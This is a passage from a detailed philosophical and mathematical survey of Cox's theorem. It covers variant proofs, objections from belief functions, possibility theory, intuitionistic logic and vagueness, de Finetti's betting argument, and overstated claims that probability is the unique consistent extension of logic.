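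By R3, plausibility depends only on the ratio of worlds. Adding an irrelevant fact with two possible values turns two worlds out of three into four out of six and leaves the plausibility unchanged. R4 requires that, over a common denominator, more worlds be more plausible, so a larger ratio is more plausible. The rescaled plausibility of m worlds out of n is therefore m/n, and the sum and product rules follow from counting. R4 is needed to exclude the rule with only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, which satisfies R1, R2 and R3.

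A pair of dice is the easiest case. It has 36 worlds, and six of them give a total of seven. The theorem is stronger than Cox's because it determines the probabilities themselves as well as the rules for them, so the exact statement of X is very important. In a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, three boxes have two drawers each, with one coin in each drawer. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each kind, but you don't know which box is which. You open a drawer in the second box and find gold. If X describes only that box, there are two worlds, and the other drawer holds gold with probability 1/2. If X also describes the other two boxes, there are six worlds. The other drawer holds gold in four of them, so the probability is 2/3.

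Unequal probabilities must come from hidden detail of this kind. For an urn with three red balls and two white ones, X must mention the five balls, not just the two colours. Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge can be put into such a form. A reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's summary of the paper, objected that R4 gives every possible world a non-zero probability. The reply was that we have no basis for giving zero to a world that our information doesn't rule out. This is convincing only if X contains everything we know.

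All the probabilities are rational numbers, and the additivity is finite. For infinite problems Van Horn takes limits. Suppose that x and y lie between 0 and 1, with y less than x². The probability that y is also less than (1 − x)² is 1/4, the limit of the ratios of counts on finer and finer grids. Measure theory guarantees such limits for a large class of problems, but countable additivity then comes from measure theory, not from the four requirements.

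Van Horn's proof builds on one by Clayton and Waddington, which uses eleven assumptions. Their proof stays closer to Cox, because it proves as theorems that the density condition holds and that F is strictly increasing.

### Work since 2024

Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, instead takes modern probability as given and looks for the logic that it represents. The system has nine rules of inference and allows "and" to join an infinite list of statements. Its rules include addition, multiplication and continuity, so it matches countably additive probability by design and doesn't derive it.

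*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) lists axioms in Cox's style with an F that is continuous but need not be strictly increasing. It claims that taking the minimum for "and" yields possibility theory, in which "A or B" has the larger of the two plausibilities, and that multiplication yields probability if we also impose additivity. The claim about probability therefore assumes additivity, which Cox set out to prove. The claim about possibility theory is mistaken. The example of the car that won't start satisfies all the axioms with the minimum, but "battery or tank" has plausibility 0.8 there, while the larger of the plausibilities of "battery" and "tank" is 0.7. If we did take the larger value for "or", then for every A, either A or "not A" would need plausibility 1. The negation function would give the other 0, so every plausibility would be 0 or 1.

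Grillo's *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) constructs the propositions about an experiment repeated any number of times, even infinitely often. The construction also works where the ordinary laws of "and" and "or" fail, as they do for propositions about quantum systems. Grillo plans to use it for a theory of reasonable expectation in Cox's sense, but has not yet derived any rules of probability from it. Infinite repetition could also help with dice, because it would provide the infinite sequences to which sequential continuity applies.

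| Proof | In place of density | Role of associativity | A pair of dice | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terenin and Draper | Independent repetition | Solved by Aczél's theorem | Covered if F is also assumed continuous and strictly increasing | Countable, from sequential continuity |
| Arnborg and Sjödin | Refinability and information independence | Holds for the triples that refinement supplies | Covered | Finite |
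| Knuth and Skilling | Unlimited copies and an Archimedean assumption | Used for "or" and again for chains | Covered if we imagine further possibilities | Finite |
| Dupré and Tipler | Strong rescaling | None | Covered | Finite |
| Van Horn (2017) | Invariance under new symbols and irrelevant facts | None | Covered, with equal probabilities unless X adds detail | Finite, with limits for infinite problems |

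## Judging the assumptions about belief

Most proofs of Cox's theorem, including most of those that avoid the density condition, begin by assigning each proposition one real number. Cox also assumed that the number for A determines the number for "not A", and that "not not A" means the same as A. No theorem about functions can support these assumptions, because they concern belief and logic.

### One number for each proposition

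In the 2003 guide, Van Horn defends representing plausibilities as real numbers by noting that we use them to measure quantities such as time and temperature, but adds that this assumption is arguably what most separates the Bayesian approach from its rivals. It implies that of any two propositions, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible, which Van Horn calls universal comparability. Halpern considers this a strong assumption because it leaves no room for beliefs that we can't compare.

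Suppose you can't say whether life around the star Sirius is more or less plausible than drawing a red card from a full deck. If you find them equally plausible, removing one black card from the deck should make drawing a red card the more plausible of the two. If you still can't say which is more plausible, you didn't find them equally plausible, and no pair of numbers describes your opinion.

A defender of real numbers can compare this to judging weights by hand. We may not notice a difference of a gram, but each object still has a definite weight. This reply suits Jaynes and Van Horn, for whom a plausibility belongs to the information X and not to anyone's state of mind. It is less convincing if plausibilities are the opinions of actual people. Snow (1999), in *smets on cox*, treats it as an empirical question whether beliefs have such a simple structure, and thinks Cox knew this kind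 of argument couldn't settle it.

George Boole, whose algebra of logic Cox extended, wrote in 1854 that it would be unphilosophical to think the strength of an expectation, viewed as an emotion, "capable of being referred to any numerical standard" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*). Statisticians, psychologists and economists now use many models of belief that go beyond a single probability.

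### Ignorance about Sirius

The main reason for wanting two numbers is to represent ignorance. Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, asked whether there are living things in orbit around Sirius. Most of us have no idea. If we give "life" and "no life" equal probabilities, life gets 1/2. If we instead divide the possibilities into life, planets without life, and no planets, and give them equal probabilities, life gets 1/3. Shafer's alternative is to give belief 0 to both "life" and "no life" and leave the rest uncommitted, which we can do however we divide the possibilities.

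Van Horn replies, with an argument probably due to Jaynes, that the two divisions describe different states of information, so they may give life different probabilities. Someone who lists "planets without life" but not "life without planets" knows that life needs planets. Without that knowledge, there are four combinations of life and planets, and two of them include life. With it, "life without planets" is ruled out, and only one of the remaining three includes life.

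This answers the charge of inconsistency, but everyone Shafer had in mind already knew that life needs planets, along with many other relevant facts. Adding any of these facts to the listed information can change the probability, and it isn't clear where to stop. Van Horn admits that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance. Jaynes's own method is to find changes to the problem that leave our information the same and require the probabilities to stay the same too, but this can allow several answers or none.

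Shafer's answer also has the drawback of giving "there is life around Sirius" and "there are planets around Sirius" the same numbers, belief 0 for the proposition and belief 0 for its negation. Life requires planets but not the reverse, so it is hard to see how life could be as plausible as planets. Van Horn's 2017 proof explicitly requires life to be less plausible. A defender can answer that belief functions measure how far the evidence supports a proposition, and that here there is no evidence for either. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't what Cox meant by plausibility.

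Probability can represent ignorance without a second number. In an example modelled on one by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture. If all the mixtures are equally plausible, the probability of drawing black is 0.5 for both urns. But if you draw a black ball and put it back, the probability that the next is black stays 0.5 for the known urn and rises to 0.67 for the unknown one. After ten such draws, it is still 0.5 for the known urn and about 0.92 for the unknown one. The ignorance shows up in the plausibilities given further information, which are also part of Cox's framework.

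Probability can't represent the preference many people have for betting on the known urn, whichever colour wins the prize. If they maximise their expected winnings, one number per proposition makes the two urns equally good for the first draw. Van Horn objects that two-number theories lack this simple rule for decisions. People who keep the preference after thinking it over will see the same fact as a reason to want a second number.

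### Negation as a function of plausibility

In Shafer's theory, evidence can support a proposition without dividing the support among the cases it covers. Suppose that, for the car that won't start, a mechanic's evidence commits 0.5 to "battery", 0.3 to "battery or tank" and 0.2 to "tank or starter". The belief in a proposition is the total committed to propositions that imply it, so "battery" has belief 0.5 and "tank" has belief 0. The upper value of a proposition is the total committed to propositions compatible with it, which is 0.8 for "battery" and 0.5 for "tank". It always equals 1 minus the belief in the negation. (Shafer's word for the upper value is "plausibility", which has a wider meaning here.)

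Upper values obey the product rule. Suppose a test rules out the battery. Dempster's rule, the standard way of updating belief functions, removes the battery from each proposition and rescales the remaining commitments to add up to 1. The 0.5 disappears, the 0.3 goes to "tank", and the 0.2 stays with "tank or starter". After rescaling, "tank" has 0.6 and "tank or starter" has 0.4, so the starter's upper value is 0.4. Before the test, the upper values were 0.2 for the starter and 0.5 for "not battery", and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The same holds for any two propositions. The conjunction function is therefore multiplication, which is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, so Aczél's theorem gives no reason to reject belief functions.

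Upper values differ from probabilities because the upper value of a proposition does not determine the upper value of its negation. "Tank" and "tank or starter" both have upper value 0.5, but their negations, "battery or starter" and "battery", have upper values 1 and 0.8.

Possibility theory applies when the propositions that receive support form a chain, each implying the next. If the evidence commits 0.6 to "battery", 0.2 to "battery or tank" and 0.2 to all three causes together, the upper values, called possibilities, are 1 for the battery, 0.4 for the tank and 0.2 for the starter. The beliefs are called necessities, and the battery's necessity is 0.6. Dubois and Prade, whom Van Horn quotes, write that the possibilities of an event and of its contrary are "but weakly linked". One of the two must be 1, but the other can take any value from 0 to 1.

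A believer who looks only at upper values does have one number for each proposition, but Cox needs the stronger assumption that this number completely describes the uncertainty about A. The derivation uses this assumption through the negation function S, which gives the plausibility of "not A" from that of A. Van Horn accepts that the assumption holds if and only if such a function exists. If the plausibilities of A and "not A" can vary independently, we need both numbers to describe our uncertainty about A.

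Terenin and Draper justify the negation function by pointing out that every proposition has exactly one negation, but this doesn't show that the degree of belief in a proposition determines the degree of belief in its negation. Every country has exactly one capital, but the population of a country doesn't determine the population of its capital.

Philippe Smets, who developed a version of Shafer's theory called the transferable belief model, also objected to Jaynes's defence of the assumption. In *About Cox approach*, a message to a mailing list, Smets (1999) calls it "quite shallow" and offers a counterexample. All you know about the person behind your door is that he is a man, and then he coughs. Coughing is common among men without lung cancer and more common among men with it, so your belief that he has lung cancer rises slightly. Smets doesn't think your belief that he is free of it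 should fall.

In reply, Van Horn (1999), in *Re: About Cox approach*, argued that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so evidence for one must be evidence against the other. Kathryn Laskey (1999), in the same exchange, used a numerical example to show that Smets's position doesn't contradict logic. Someone might have belief 0.000001 in lung cancer and 0.95 in its absence, with 0.049999 uncommitted. The cough raises the belief in lung cancer to 0.00001 by drawing on the uncommitted part, and the 0.95 doesn't change. Similarly, when someone proves an open conjecture, the conjecture goes from unproven to proven, but its negation remains unproven.

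Smets's position is consistent, but the cough example is a poor argument for it. Suppose that 100 men in 100,000 have lung cancer, that 60 of them cough, and that 9,990 of the others cough. Then about 99.4 per cent of the 10,050 men who cough do not have lung cancer, compared with 99.9 per cent of all men. Anyone who knew these figures should become slightly less confident that the man is free of cancer after learning that he coughs. Smets's intuition fits better with a measure of how much evidence has accumulated on each side, since the amount on one side needn't fall when evidence is added to the other.

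Laskey prefers probability and isn't convinced that Dempster's rule is justified. Other ways of updating tend to produce intervals that are too wide and that evidence narrows too slowly. In a later message, Van Horn asked Smets for cases in which representing belief with two numbers gives better results than properly applied Bayesian methods.

In *The Geometry of Knowing*, Moriba Jah simulated two days of tracking an object in orbit, with an added manoeuvre and a measurement error, and compared a standard probabilistic filter with one based on possibility theory. Both reached a final accuracy of about one metre. The possibilistic filter gave earlier warning of a kilometre-scale disturbance, while the probabilistic filter gave no lasting sign of it. But a probabilistic model that allowed for manoeuvres might also have given a warning, so the test is better evidence about that filter than about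 probability.

### Classical logic

The negation step also relies on classical logic, because Cox's derivation treats "not not A" as the same proposition as A. This amounts to assuming the law of excluded middle, that either A or "not A" is true. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argues in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that the theorem's logical assumptions keep it from showing that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

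The best-known logic without the law of double negation is intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a proposition requires a way of establishing it. A commenter on Bayesium's *probability theory does not extend logic* suggests thinking of intuitionistic propositions as open sets. Suppose we can measure a quantity q as precisely as we like, but never exactly, and let A be "q is not 0". If A is true, some measurement will establish it, but no measurement can establish that q is exactly 0, so "not A" can never be established. Therefore "not not A" always holds, even though A may not.

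Grouping is unaffected, since "(A and B) and C" still means the same as "A and (B and C)". Excluded middle therefore plays no part in deriving the associativity equation, and Colyvan's objection, like Shafer's, threatens the sum rule but not the product rule. If "A or not A" isn't certain, the plausibilities of A and "not A" can add up to less than 1. Smets proposed the same inequality for degrees of belief. (Vukutu's *Limits of Bayesianism* mentions an irony here: Kolmogorov, who wrote the standard axioms of probability, also helped to formalise intuitionistic logic.)

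Colyvan (2008), in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, applies the objection to vague terms. Uncertainty about a vague statement differs from ignorance. In an example from Dorr (2003), *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, we hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and we would still hesitate if we knew all the facts. We also hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but only because we lack the facts. Colyvan argues that there is no adequate defence of classical logic for vague terms, and that subjects which use them therefore need methods other than probability.

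Van Horn's guide avoids the problem by limiting the theorem to propositions that are definitely true or false. "Jim is over six feet tall" is one example, and we can have some degree of confidence in it after seeing Jim sitting at a table. The limit excludes "Jim is tall", which may be only partly true even if we know his exact height. A vague statement can still serve as evidence when someone makes it, because "Mary said that Jim is tall" is either true or false.

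This restriction protects the theorem but narrows its conclusion. How much it does so depends on how often we can replace a vague claim with a precise one. An ecologist can give a probability that fewer than 40 species of bird will nest in a wood in 2030. The probability that the wood's biodiversity is declining, an example from Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment*, depends on what we count as biodiversity, and studying the wood more closely won't settle that. The risk analysts Morgan and Henrion wrote that such imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Colyvan replied that this claim itself uses at least four vague terms.

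### Starting values, scales and bets

Even if we grant every premise, the product and sum rules only let us calculate some probabilities from others. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) call this the calculation problem. They distinguish it from the measurement problem of finding the probabilities to start from, which Cox's axioms don't solve.

*From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) discusses two calculations that follow the product and sum rules exactly but reach different conclusions. Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise, and began by treating every long-run frequency of sunrises between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 10,000 sunrises in a row, the next one has probability 0.9999, but the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day forever still has probability 0. Harold Jeffreys instead gave that hypothesis a starting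 probability of 1/2, and the same 10,000 sunrises raise it to 0.9999.

Fiorillo and colleagues propose to solve the measurement problem by spreading probability evenly over indivisible possibilities. They accept that if we distinguish only "the sun will rise tomorrow" and its negation, each gets 1/2, and they attribute this result to the list of possibilities being too crude. For infinite lists they use infinitely small numbers, so that infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to 1. Infinitely small numbers aren't real numbers, so this solution gives up Cox's first premise.

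The theorem also doesn't show that it is wrong to report, say, the squares of probabilities. These numbers cause trouble only if someone uses them as if they were ordinary probabilities, for instance as betting prices.

Bruno de Finetti's betting argument does fix the scale. As Terenin and Draper describe it, you set a price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and an opponent chooses whether to buy the ticket from you or sell it to you at that price. If you price heads and tails at 0.25 each, the opponent buys both tickets for 0.5 and collects 1 however the coin lands. De Finetti showed that prices that rule out such a sure loss must obey the rules of probability, except countable additivity. This conclusion is stronger than Cox's because the prices themselves must be probabilities. The argument also requires neither continuity nor a supply of extra propositions. But de Finetti assumes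 that you will accept any combination of these trades and care only about the total money. Cox assumes nothing about money or choice, but needs the functions F and S. Neither argument supplies the starting values, and both assume one number for each proposition. Someone who would pay at most 0.1 for a ticket on life around Sirius, and sell one for no less than 0.9, has two numbers and still avoids a sure loss.

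Norton argues in the chapter *Not Bayes* that both arguments already contain the rules of probability in their assumptions. This fairly describes what each premise contributes, but a derivation can still be useful if its premises are easier to assess than its conclusion. Few people have direct intuitions about whether the plausibilities of A and "not A" should have a constant sum, but many more can say whether they would buy and sell at the same price.

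### "The unique consistent extension of logic"

Van Horn opens the 2017 paper with Jaynes's claim that the rules of probability are "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference". Other writers have often repeated the claim without its conditions. In *counterexample to cox* (1999), Snow complained that people had misread Cox's work as "legislation for the obligatory use" of single probability distributions.

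In *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026) call probability "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". They attribute three assumptions to Cox: real numbers represent degrees of belief, the system reduces to classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. Costa lists nearly the same three. These three assumptions don't establish that uniqueness, because the rule that gives 1/2 to every undecided proposition meets all of them, and no rescaling turns it into probability.

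Ranftl and colleagues add in their main text that the probability of a statement is directly related to that of its negation, but that rule also satisfies this condition. They omit the requirements that one function F determine the plausibility of every conjunction from the same two inputs, that F be continuous and strictly increasing, and that there be enough propositions for the equation to hold on the whole scale. They also describe the result as unique up to a constant exponent, which is true only once the product rule has its usual form.

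*A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) takes "common sense" to mean continuity but doesn't require strict increase, so its three assumptions still allow the weakest-link formula. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists comparability among "basic consistency requirements", but comparability is not a requirement of consistency, since Laskey's numbers for lung cancer contain no contradiction. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) is much better because it makes the claim only for those who accept the assumptions of Cox's theorem. However, it applies the result to "continuous truth" as well as plausibility, and so confuses two things that Van Horn distinguishes in replying to the vagueness objection.

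The omission matters most where people are choosing between probability and a rival. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, uses Cox's theorem to argue that courts should compare two parties' explanations using posterior odds. Lazic lists belief functions among the alternatives that legal scholars have proposed, but introduces real numbers as "a convenient and expressive representational framework" and calls the remaining requirements minimal. None of these requirements mentions a negation function.

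Suppose the evidence in a civil case supports a belief of 0.4 in the claimant's account and 0.1 in its negation, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. The claimant wins if the court asks which side the evidence supports more, but loses if it asks whether belief in the claim exceeds one half. With a single probability, the two questions always have the same answer, so a court that uses a single probability for convenience settles a point of law without discussing it.
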